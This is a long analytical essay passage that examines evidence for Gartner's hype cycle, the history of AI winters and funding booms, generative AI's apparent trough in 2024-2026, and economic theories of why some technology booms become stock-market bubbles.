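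Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, wrote that researchers had been "scarcely successful" in verifying the hype cycle. They offered some support for it from publication data on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many phone screens. However, they described the fit as qualitative, and OLEDs were one of many examples they had tested.

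On the whole, researchers have shown more convincingly that hype exists than that recovery follows it. Shi and Herniman complain that academic studies, which measure hype through patents, media coverage or searches, have done little more than confirm that it happens. The conference paper *Modeling Hype* calls the evidence for hype-cycle dynamics "mixed".

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) says a study of 151 technologies showed that most of them go through all five stages before they are widely accepted, which would contradict The Economist. The study it cites is Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), *Picking the ICT technology winners*. According to the abstract, they used six indices to rank the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 and to look for early signs of change. The abstract reports no test of whether the technologies followed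 the curve.

Their top ten includes quantum computing, human augmentation and autonomous vehicles, none of which was in widespread use by 2017. Even if most of the 151 dots had moved through all five stages, this would mainly have shown how Gartner moves its dots, because its chart has only one line and can't show a technology taking a different path.

### Why Gartner's charts make a poor sample

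Nearly all attempts to count hype cycles start from Gartner's charts, because nobody else has published comparable records for so many technologies over so many years. The charts are a flawed sample in several ways, and the flaws don't all bias the count in the same direction.

Gartner (2016) says it chose the technologies on that year's emerging-technologies chart from more than 2,000 candidates, focusing on those that promised a high degree of competitive advantage over the next five to ten years. Success rates from such charts therefore apply to technologies that had already impressed Gartner's analysts, and the rate for all new technologies is probably lower. The charts also omit successful technologies that the analysts overlooked, so they probably understate how often technologies succeed without attracting much attention.

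Gartner now says that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the hype cycle. One of its analysts has described a three-year limit on how long a technology can stay on the chart. If Gartner strictly enforced that limit, most technologies would leave the chart before they could finish the cycle. Researchers have to look elsewhere to find out what became of technologies that leave early, and counting them all as failures would make complete cycles look rarer than they are. Gartner is also reluctant to move dots backwards, which hides relapses and makes complete cycles look more common than they are.

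**Names change.** Some commenters on MetaFilter thought Mullany had tracked buzzwords rather than technologies. One objected to his treatment of mesh networking, in which devices pass messages to one another. People had expected neighbourhoods to share internet access this way, which mostly didn't happen. But 64 million gas and electricity meters were in operation by then, and the commenter said virtually all of them used mesh networks to send data to utility companies. Whether mesh networking failed depends on whether one judges the technique or the original plan for it.

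An analyst can also mistake separate technologies for versions of the same one. Mullany treated Bitcoin as the latest version of internet micropayments, an old idea for paying very small sums online. A commenter replied that Bitcoin was designed to solve a different problem.

Relabelling can change the results a lot. Suppose that 10 of the 30 technologies that never left the trough in the earlier calculation actually came back under new names, and that Gartner charted the new names as separate technologies that rose without a trough. Each recovery would then appear in the data as one failure and one steady success. Merging the duplicates reduces the 100 technologies to 90, of which 50 entered the trough and 30 recovered. The recovery rate rises from 40% to 60%, and the share that completes the cycle rises from 20% to 33%.

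**News and search counts measure attention, which can differ from expectations.** They avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on Gartner. But a scandal increases news coverage while lowering expectations, and people may stop searching for a technology either because they have lost interest or because they use it every day. Shi and Herniman add that early adopters tend to read technical publications while later ones follow the mainstream media, so the date of the peak may depend on which publications a researcher counts.

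According to Gartner's 2003 guide, the media mainly drive the first part of the curve, while performance and adoption mainly drive the second. On that account, news counts are a reasonable test of the rise and fall but a poor test of the recovery, since a technology on the plateau could have millions of users and get hardly any press.

**People remember the survivors.** Mullany, whom Gerard quotes, attributes the hype cycle's reputation to two biases. The first is that we remember successful technologies more easily than failures because they are all around us. Railways and the internet quickly come to mind as examples of recovery, while hardly anyone thinks of emergent computing. The second is that we remember our predictions as better than they were. Mullany recovered some of the forgotten names by going back to the old charts.

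### Can the curve predict timing?

None of these studies shows that the hype cycle can predict when a technology will reach its next stage. They compare a technology's history with the curve only once most of that history is over. To test the timing, a researcher would have to compare the dates predicted in Gartner's original charts with the actual dates, then check whether the errors were smaller than those of a simple rule, such as giving every technology the same average wait.

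Gartner publishes estimates of how many years each technology needs to reach the mainstream, which would allow part of such a test. Some of these estimates look good. Gartner (2010) expected media tablets to become mainstream in less than five years, and they did, but it made this forecast in August 2010, four months after Apple's iPad went on sale. Analytics India Magazine also cites tablets, starting from Gartner's 2005 chart, as an example of what it calls remarkable accuracy in predicting when technologies would go mainstream.

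Other forecasts look worse. In 1995 Gartner placed speech recognition near the end of the curve, but Mullany thought the technology matched human performance only around 2016, if then. Gartner also kept pushing back its forecast for autonomous vehicles. In 2015 it thought they were five to ten years from the mainstream, or between 2020 and 2025. In 2016 it changed this to more than ten years, or any time after 2026, which had no latest date and so couldn't turn out to be too early.

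A selection of hits and misses like this can't settle how accurate Gartner is. Even a full count wouldn't show whether the hype cycle helps, because an analyst may predict adoption well just by knowing the products and customers. In 2010, for example, Gartner forecast that cloud computing would be mainstream in less than five years and that it would "soon experience disillusionment" among business users. The adoption forecast needed only a good sense of the market, and it turned out well. The forecast of disillusionment came from the hype cycle, but The Economist, looking back in 2024, saw no bust.

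## Has AI itself followed the hype cycle?

Linden and Fenn's "phoenix" label for AI implies more than one slump, and popular histories usually describe two AI winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that only the second happened.

### The funding cuts of the 1970s

Early AI research depended on a handful of funders, most of them military. In the 1960s ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. This made the field vulnerable whenever a funder lost interest. In 1966 a government-sponsored panel called ALPAC wrote a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's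 Science Research Council against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence. The same year, Congress barred ARPA from funding research with no direct military use.

The hype cycle explains the 1966 cut fairly well, since the panel had judged the researchers' results inadequate. It explains the 1973 cuts less well. Haigh writes that the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. Congress was worried that the military had too much power over university research, a concern that had little to do with whether AI worked.

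Haigh also checked whether interest in AI had fallen. SIGART was the AI group within the ACM, a large society of computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when the AI winter was supposedly at its worst. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books through the 1970s.

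Membership numbers are weak evidence about funding, and the famous laboratories may well have had their funding cut. Haigh suggests that people remember a winter because researchers from those laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. But funding cuts alone don't make an AI winter, and interest in AI rose in the 1970s.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The boom of the 1980s was about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written rules. Engineers interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. The best-known system, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out how to configure the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. DEC estimated that XCON and a sister system saved it over $40 million a year, according to another Haigh column,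 *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM.

Start-ups sold tools for building expert systems, and others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Japan's government was funding a project to build more human-like computers, and fear of falling behind helped persuade American politicians to spend more. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) started a programme whose test cases included a self-driving military vehicle.

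A year later Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case to the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He said that in five years the vehicles might fail, the Japanese government might give up, every start-up might collapse, and researchers might rename their projects to avoid any connection with AI. Some people were already calling this scenario the "AI winter". Haigh thinks it came true by the end of the decade, just as McDermott described it. McDermott worked in the field and was already blaming excessive expectations before the crash, which counts in favour of insiders. But he also called the scenario unlikely, so his forecast would have received a poor Brier score.

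Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts and then had to hire other experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. The systems also couldn't learn, and they became unreliable when a case fell slightly outside their rules. Even a good system might not save much work. Senator points out, for example, that diagnosis is only a small part of what doctors do. Lisp machine makers lost their customers to companies selling cheaper general-purpose workstations. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its vehicle.

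Attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, a drop of 74%, according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of AI booms. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993, and a buyer later paid about $535,000 for its assets. Combined attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM).

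### What recovered?

A chart of conference attendance would show a complete hype cycle, with a peak in 1986, a trough around 1999 and a recovery by the early 2010s. But most people came back for statistical methods and neural networks rather than expert systems. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights.

The main AI textbooks of the 1980s left neural networks out or dismissed them in a couple of sentences. Researchers kept working on them, largely outside the leading AI centres. They often used names like "machine learning" for their work, partly because the AI winter had given "artificial intelligence" a bad reputation. In 1996 NCR put a neural network into its cheque-reading machines. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition competition, and it easily beat programs that other teams had refined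 for years.

Expert systems became ordinary software. Oracle added rule processing to its databases, and other companies sold much the same idea in the 1990s as "business logic". So expert systems arguably reached a modest plateau under other names. But this did not help the companies that had specialised in them. Senator lists the four most prominent, and none exists today.

Neural networks probably fit the hype cycle better than AI as a whole does. They caused excitement in the late 1950s, fell out of favour after a 1969 book showed how little the simplest kind could do, and eventually succeeded. But success took about forty years, twice as long as Gartner allows for its slowest technologies, and an investor in 1970 could hardly have planned for it.

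In *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as a changing portfolio of techniques, each with its own hype cycle. They collected 16 drawings of AI's history and rescaled each to run from −10 in its coldest year to +10 in its hottest. The drawings typically showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter. None showed the research boom of 2000 to 2010 in software agents and the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines. (The agreement between the drawings is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who draw such charts may well have learned the story from one another.)

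Software agents have been through the hype cycle more than once. In a 1996 article, the researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies ignoring agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but three years later he conceded that expectations had been too high. Gartner now places agents at the peak again.

### Where investors put their money

If AI is a portfolio, money could leave one technique without leaving the field. The Chinese publication Dongcha Beating looked for this pattern in the study that Huxiu carried in December 2026. Its researchers divided AI's history since 1956 into fifteen waves of enthusiasm. They used industry rankings, stock exchange listings, lists of defunct companies and research reports to identify the companies that mattered in each wave, then traced each company's funding, valuation and fate. Their database covers 914 companies, 1,742 funding rounds and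 valuations, and a collection of dated promises.

The researchers added up the funding for each wave in each year, in 2025 dollars. In 84 cases they could compare a year with the one before, and in 14 of those (17%) funding had fallen by more than half. Some of the falls lasted longer than a year:

| Branch of AI | Peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2020 | Down 67% over the next two years |
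| Enterprise AI, including automation of office tasks | $5.1 billion in 2021 | Under $0.7 billion a year on average over the next two years, down 86% |
| AI in medicine | 2021 | Down 75% over the next two years |
| Self-driving cars | $11.1 billion in 2021 | $1.7 billion in 2023, then $18.7 billion in the first 11 months of 2026 |

Private investment in AI as a whole fell much less, according to figures the researchers took from Stanford University's AI Index. It dropped 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then reached $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest fall in any single year since 2013 was 22%. Investors came to favour companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These companies raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $93.1 billion in 2025.

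The figures fit that description but don't prove it, because they are totals and don't show what individual investors did. A total also tends to be steadier than its parts. If one of ten equally funded branches loses 80% of its money and the other nine stay level, the total falls by only 8%, even though no money has moved between branches.

The finding that money rarely leaves AI also rests on a short period. The yearly comparison for AI as a whole starts in 2013, so it includes no AI winter, and the researchers agree that money and people left together in the late 1980s. Their database also has little data on the early waves. Of the 188 companies in it that were bought, closed or otherwise ended, only 25 ended before 2010. Because the researchers chose companies that mattered, the database probably leaves out many small failures, and the AI Index mostly omits Chinese state funds.

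Self-driving cars are the best example in the database of a branch that recovered, but the recovery mostly benefited one company. From 2016 to 2021, 35 self-driving companies raised money, and Cruise received the largest share of it, 23%. From 2024 to 2026, Waymo received 68%. Cruise lost more than $10 billion and didn't survive as an independent company. Someone who correctly predicted in 2023 that investors would return to self-driving cars could still have lost everything by backing the wrong company.

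Investors may also find it harder to move their money to another branch of AI next time. Frontier model companies raised $294.2 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with $18.7 billion for self-driving cars and $15.4 billion for AI chips. If investors lost interest in frontier models, funding for the other branches would have to grow enormously to make up the difference.

### Generative AI as a live test

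Generative AI lets us test the hype cycle on forecasts made before the outcome was known. Gartner put it at the Peak of Inflated Expectations in 2023, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had moved it past the peak and towards the trough. For 2025, BigDATAwire (2025) describes it as in the trough, while a Financial Times column, FT Chinese's *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'*, describes it as still sliding in. According to Jikguard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* (2025), Gartner expected in 2025 that it would reach the plateau in about two to five years, which means between 2027 and 2030.

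In January 2026, Gartner placed AI as a whole in the trough. In October, it released a public summary of that year's AI chart, but the summary gives no position for generative AI (Gartner, 2026).

This steady progress along the curve is, on its own, weak evidence that AI followed the hype cycle, because Gartner's analysts rarely move a technology backwards. Other people also placed generative AI elsewhere on the curve. Senator, writing for the 2026 AAAI conference, thought it was "just approaching the peak".

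In August 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* noted that only about 5% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. (The figure is 4.8% in OODA Loop's copy of the article and 5.1% in another copy, headed *Free exchange*.) In May 2025 the magazine published *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, in which Gartner's John-David Lovelock bet that the trough would last until the end of 2026.

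Companies were disappointed. The Economist cites the data provider S&P Global, which found that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The head of the payments company Klarna admitted that he had cut too many customer-service jobs and was hiring people again. In a survey by Gartner (2025), only 25% of workers said they had used generative AI to greatly reduce the effort a critical task required.

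But other expected signs of a trough didn't appear. Funding for frontier model companies tripled from 2024 to 2025, according to Dongcha Beating, although Fortune had warned in August 2024 that investment could dry up. Use also kept growing. Sam Altman said in spring 2025 that some 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, twice as many as in February.

In May 2025 The Economist wrote that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft earned meagre revenue from selling AI through their cloud services compared with their investments. Much of that revenue came from AI start-ups, some of which the three companies had funded. By January 2026, though, Lovelock saw no problem with the revenue flowing into AI.

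Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) tested Gartner's placement more systematically in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*. They looked at venture capital, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and news coverage, all of which they expected to fall if people were losing faith. They found strong growth overall, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works. Media attention went up and down, and web traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which the researchers suspect was because students were on holiday.

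Their results are strong evidence against the claim that interest and investment in generative AI collapsed. They are weaker evidence against the claim that corporate buyers were disappointed, because a manager can cancel a failed project while investors invest heavily in the supplier and employees use a chatbot at home.

Suppliers merged and closed, which is one sign of a trough, but the evidence is weak. In the Dongcha Beating database, 21 companies making generative AI applications had ended by late 2026. Larger companies had absorbed 19 of them, either by buying them or by licensing their technology and hiring their staff. In every period the researchers examined, including the boom years, larger companies absorbed between 60% and 83% of the AI companies that ended.

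### Disappointed customers and better models

AI models kept improving through 2024 and 2025, although many people took the disappointment of those years as a sign that the technology itself was stalling. AI companies released more capable models every few months, and the best scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, kept rising. Gartner wrote in its October 2026 summary that concerns about generative AI have shifted from what the models can do to how reliable the applications are and whether they pay off.

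The reasons companies gave for their troubles also had little to do with a slowdown in research. The Economist mentions data stuck in old computer systems, difficulty hiring skilled staff, and fear that a chatbot's mistake would damage the brand. According to BigDATAwire, only 43% of organisations told Gartner that their data was ready for AI. A company with these problems would struggle whether models were improving quickly or slowly, so its struggles have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a slowdown. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, talked about a "capability overhang", meaning that models could already do more than companies had worked out how to use. (Microsoft sells AI, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation.)

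The Economist had raised similar doubts in June 2020. According to Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who summarised its articles at the time, most companies were having trouble getting value from AI, and researchers were starting to wonder whether progress had stalled. The magazine thought another AI winter unlikely but suggested there might be an "AI autumn". Investment did fall in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that decline, but Dongcha Beating attributes the decline to rising interest rates and a general slump in technology shares.

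Corporate disappointment can still be an early sign of a technical limit, as it was in the 1980s. DEC needed 59 people to maintain its expert systems because the systems couldn't learn, which better management wouldn't have fixed. Some of today's complaints could also reflect technical limits. Messy data is mostly the customer's problem, but unreliability may come from the model itself. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. To learn which kind of problem caused the cancellations, someone would have to do more than count them; they would have to give newer models the same tasks and see whether they still fail.

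## Why do some technology booms become financial bubbles?

A technology can be important without producing a financial bubble. Insulin and broadcast radio both reached the American public in the early 1920s. Radio shares went through one of the most extreme booms and busts on record, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, even though it transformed the care of diabetic children.

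To find out why some technology booms become bubbles, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They chose them from research on long waves of economic growth, which had listed innovations by economic importance, whether or not there had been a bubble. Most histories of bubbles leave out the innovations that didn't have one, so they can't show what causes bubbles. For each innovation, Goldfarb and Kirsch read newspapers of the time to see how people expected to make money from it. Where no database of share prices existed, they sometimes compiled their own.

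### Four ingredients

They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely. One is uncertainty, more about who will profit from a technology than about whether it is useful. In the early 1920s anyone could hear that radio worked, but nobody knew who would make money from it. Department stores broadcast programmes to attract shoppers, and RCA broadcast to sell radio sets. The profits might have gone to broadcasters, set makers or transmitter makers, so investors with different theories could all find a reason to buy. A strong patent has the opposite effect because it concentrates investors' bets on one company.

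Investors also need shares that let them bet on the technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a company a "pure play" if its fortunes depend on a single technology. Tesla is a pure play on electric cars, but General Motors is not. If the only companies selling a technology are private or sell many other products, its prospects can't affect any share price much.

A bubble also needs a story that gets many people to believe the same thing at once. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public. The *Hindenburg* disaster had the opposite effect, abruptly ending interest in airships. Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic, was harder to tell a story about.

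The last ingredient is novice investors. In Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019), Goldfarb warned against buying shares in a technology because you use it. You may be right that it is useful but underestimate how hard it is to make money from it. The dot-com boom had many novices, even among professional investors. Venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s, and recent entrants made 40% by 2000. Customers of the cheap online broker E\*Trade were over seven times as likely to buy shares with borrowed money as customers of the full-service broker Merrill Lynch.

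It is hard to say how much of the damage novices cause, because their arrival may be partly a result of the boom. Goldfarb and Kirsch acknowledge that rising markets attract them.

### Radio, the telephone and the electric light

Radio had all four ingredients. RCA's share price rose 13-fold, from $43 to $568, then fell 97% to $15. Even an investor who bought in January 1926, well before the frenzy, and held until 1932 would have lost 65%. Americans kept buying radios through the Depression, but Goldfarb and Kirsch note that RCA's share price, counting dividends, didn't return to its 1929 level until the 1960s. By then the company made most of its money from television.

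The early telephone was at least as uncertain and astonishing, but very few people could invest in it. In 1879 National Bell had 338 shareholders, and 12 of them owned 56% of the shares. The others held more than 11 shares each on average, with a face value of over $1,100, or three times what a typical American worker earned in a year. Most of the public was shut out when the share price jumped from $50 to $600.

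American Bell shares became easier to buy in 1881, and a milder boom and bust followed. The shares rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to a low of $150, close to the 1881 price, by the summer of 1884, while the company's patents were still in court. In 1887 the Supreme Court gave Bell broad rights over voice transmission by wire, and the share price settled between $200 and $230.

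The telephone came forty years before radio and had a powerful patent, so limited access may not explain the whole difference. Goldfarb and Kirsch offer a closer comparison in arc lighting, an early form of electric street lighting. In 1879, Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen who knew him funded his company. Most of them seem to have held their shares for the long-term returns, and the shares hardly traded.

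In London, a company selling the same system set up a string of "little Brushes", each with exclusive rights to a territory. Investors put £7 million into British electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the parent company's shares lost £600,000 in value in three days. London's stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could speculate with money they didn't have. New York's exchange settled trades the next day and kept most small companies out.

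The London crash may also have slowed the technology down. Parliament passed a restrictive lighting law with the encouragement of the gas companies, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York had electric light. (The gas companies would presumably have lobbied against their competitors anyway, so the crash probably doesn't deserve all the blame.)

### How well do the four factors predict bubbles?

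Goldfarb and Kirsch turned the factors into a score from 0 to 8, or two points each if all four count equally. *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a magazine summary of their results, in which aircraft, transistors and broadcast radio produced bubbles, while lasers, the refrigerant freon and FM radio became big businesses without a bubble.

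They then tried the framework on 30 newer technologies, including the internet, personal computers and keyhole surgery. Their university's press release, *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019), says that "in every instance" the four conditions help separate wild speculation from reasonable risk-taking. But it gives no error rate, and Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss technologies that should have produced bubbles under their theory but didn't.

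The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices invested and there was an identifiable story. Those are two of the four factors, so bubbles will tend to score highly whatever causes them. A better test would be whether the score predicts booms and busts of any kind among technologies that the public could invest in.

Hindsight is another problem. Goldfarb and Kirsch fixed the framework before they turned to the 30 recent cases, so they couldn't add a fifth factor if the first four fit poorly. But they already knew how the dot-com boom had ended when they judged how uncertain its business models were and how seductive its story was.

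Forecasts avoid this problem, and Goldfarb made a few in *Exploring Bubble Trouble* (Maryland Today, February 2019). He thought a bubble was forming in machine learning, particularly in self-driving cars, and that Tesla was overvalued. He also called Bitcoin a burst bubble. Funding for self-driving companies did slump after 2021, before recovering. But Tesla's shares rose more than tenfold over the next three years, and Bitcoin rose from about $4,000 at the time of his forecast to more than $60,000 in 2021. Anyone who bet on his judgement would have lost a lot of money, though he may still have been right about Tesla, since an overvalued stock can keep rising.

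*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) used statistical tests to look for bubbles in the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It detected bubbles for about 73% of the innovations, or roughly 37, according to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bubbles were more likely for innovations that differed radically from existing products and for those that helped other industries grow, as the smartphone did for apps.

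That 73% covers only innovations that turned out to be major and whose makers were publicly traded, not new technologies in general. Sorescu and colleagues also define a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a decline, so the figure includes reasonable bets that went wrong.

### Could sensible investors produce the same curve?

Suppose ten start-ups sell shares. One of them, nobody knows which, will end up worth $1,000 a share, and the other nine will be worth nothing. A fair price for each share today is about $100. When the winner emerges, the other nine collapse, even though investors paid a fair price for them. This explains why individual companies crash, but not why a whole sector would, because the ten together are worth the same as before.

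Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, proposed an explanation for booms across a whole sector. At first only a few small companies use a new technology, so its failure would barely affect most people's wealth. Investors who own many different shares can ignore that risk, so they pay a high price for shares in these companies. Good results then raise expected profits and push the price higher.

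The same good results make it more likely that the entire economy will adopt the technology. Once it does, a disappointment would hurt nearly every company at once, so owning a variety of shares would no longer protect investors. They will then hold the shares only at prices low enough to offer a higher return. Late in the revolution, this can push share prices down by more than the good news raises them. The table uses invented numbers for a share that makes a single payment, always ten years away.

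| Stage | Expected payment | Yearly return investors demand | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies experiment | $100 | 5% | $61 |
| Good results, but wide adoption still unlikely | $120 | 5.5% | $70 |
| Better results, and wide adoption almost certain | $130 | 10% | $50 |

The price falls just when the technology looks most promising. Investors in the model don't anticipate the fall, and on average they earn a fair return. The pattern appears because historians study technologies that they know the economy adopted, while investors at the time also owned shares in technologies that were never adopted.

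Pástor and Veronesi found several signs of this process in American data. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, tripled, and its sensitivity to movements in the whole market doubled. Railway shares fell further than other shares in the run-up to 1857, around the time they think the economy committed to railways.

The theory now looks much weaker. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash depends on the odd assumption that the economy makes one all-or-nothing decision about adopting the technology, on a date fixed in advance. If the economy can adopt it whenever that is best, share prices climb steadily until adoption. Pástor and Veronesi had described the two versions as very similar, but for the flexible version they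 reported only the ratio of companies' market value to book value, which can fall while share prices rise.

An approximation that Gutierrez and Ready derive shows why the date matters so much. In simplified notation,

log *P* ≈ log *P*₀ + *w* · *D*

where *P* is the share price and *P*₀ is what it would be if the economy adopted the technology today. *D* is the gap, in logarithms, between the price if adoption never happened and the price if it happened at once. The weight *w* is the fraction of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption.

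Good news raises *P*₀ and lowers *w*. For the price to crash, *w* has to drop suddenly. It does so just before a fixed deadline, when a little good news can change the expected date from "never" to "now". Without a deadline *w* drifts down gradually, and the improvement in expected profits wins. (A crash is possible in the flexible version with extreme settings, which Gutierrez and Ready consider implausible.)

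The dot-com crash doesn't fit the theory either. Under it, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready show that the profitability of dot-com companies fell sharply along with their share prices. Goldfarb and Kirsch object more broadly that theories of this kind don't explain why bubbles should be more likely when novices are around.

None of this refutes the point about hindsight. A list of technological revolutions leaves out the promising technologies that failed, and this omission affects any theory built on the list.

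### Do crashes clear the way for a technology?

The best-known theory of this sort comes from the economist Carlota Perez. In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, she argues that each technological revolution begins with an installation period, in which financiers pour money into new industries and infrastructure. A deployment period follows, in which the rest of the economy learns to use what they built. The turning point between the two usually involves a crash. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of her claim, general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, tend to produce bubbles before they produce revolutions, as happened with canals, American railways and the internet.

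Bubbles could plausibly help by funding research. Companies do too little of it because it benefits society far more than it benefits the company that pays for it. Morck (2021) suggests that manias may make up for some of this shortfall by drawing large amounts of money into fashionable technologies, even though the investors lose. Sorescu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Companies raised more money from shareholders during bubbles, and INFORMS's summary links that money to faster growth in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst.

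But Perez has only five revolutions, starting with the British industrial revolution. Even if all five fit her pattern perfectly, we couldn't tell whether a crash is nearly inevitable or only somewhat more likely than not, because a pattern that holds for just 55% of revolutions would still fit five out of five about one time in twenty. She also identified the revolutions after they had succeeded, which is the selection problem that Pástor and Veronesi describe.

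If 73% of major innovations went through a boom and bust, crashes are common around important technologies, and Perez's examples aren't unusual. But this doesn't show that a technology needs a crash before it can spread. Lasers and insulin spread without one, and in London the crash seems to have delayed electric light. Perez could fairly reply that her theory is about upheavals of the whole economy and not single products like insulin, but that would leave only her five cases as evidence.

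The theory is also not much use for predicting when a crash will come. Perez dates the age of mass production from Ford's Model T in 1908 and the age of information technology from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. The crashes followed 21 and 29 years later, in 1929 and 2000, so an investor who had the pattern right could still have mistimed a crash by eight years.

### What does a crash reveal about the technology?

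Technologies have often kept spreading after shares in the companies behind them collapsed. Goldfarb and Kirsch say the railway mania of the 1840s was several times as large, relative to the British economy, as the dot-com bubble. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, while the length of line open in Britain more than doubled. Telecoms shares crashed along with the dot-coms, but the fibre-optic cable stayed in use.

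Some early shareholders did reasonably well, though RCA's did not. The Nasdaq closed at 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 in September 2002, a 77% loss that wiped out $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, it didn't recover until 2018. But someone who bought the index on Netscape's first day and held it through the crash was still up 18% before inflation. Similarly, INFORMS reports that for the 51 innovations, shares in the innovating companies beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end.

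A crash is not evidence that a technology will turn out to be important, though people sometimes treat it as such given this history. Among technologies whose shares have boomed, nearly all the failures must have crashed too, because shares in a useless technology can't stay expensive forever. Crashes are therefore at least about as common among the failures as among the successes, so the likelihood ratio of a crash as evidence of success is no higher than about 1.

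The ratio may not be much lower than 1, however. If 73% of the successes and all of the failures crashed, the ratio would be 0.73, and a technology with a 50% chance of success before the crash would have a 42% chance after it. The true ratio is probably closer to 1, because the 73% comes from a sample that may include successes whose shares never boomed.

The damage a burst bubble does to the wider economy is also a poor guide to the technology's value. Financial History (2021) notes that a burst bubble does most harm when people bought the asset with borrowed money and important banks stand to lose. A worthless technology financed by debt could cause a deep recession, while a valuable one financed by shareholders' savings might do little damage.

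A crash shows that investors have changed their minds, usually about how much profit particular companies will make. At $86 a share, the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, about 20 times the yearly profit of the toy chain Toys "R" Us. That price made sense only if eToys would soon earn about as much profit as Toys "R" Us, but eToys' entire revenue in 1999 was $30 million. Goldfarb told Maryland Today that the 1999 Christmas season made it clear that some companies couldn't yet sell profitably over the internet because delivery was so complicated.

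By early 2001 eToys shares cost nine cents, and the company shut down that March. Investors had learned that eToys couldn't make money selling toys online. Toys "R" Us later went bankrupt too, after losing business to general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon, so the failure of eToys didn't mean that shoppers would stay loyal to toy shops.

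## When does experience in a field make forecasts better?

Experience helps people forecast only if it has taught them something that applies to the question. So although Goldfarb and Kirsch count novice investors among the causes of bubbles, people with long experience aren't necessarily the right ones to ask about AI.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and they expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under extreme time pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those cues.

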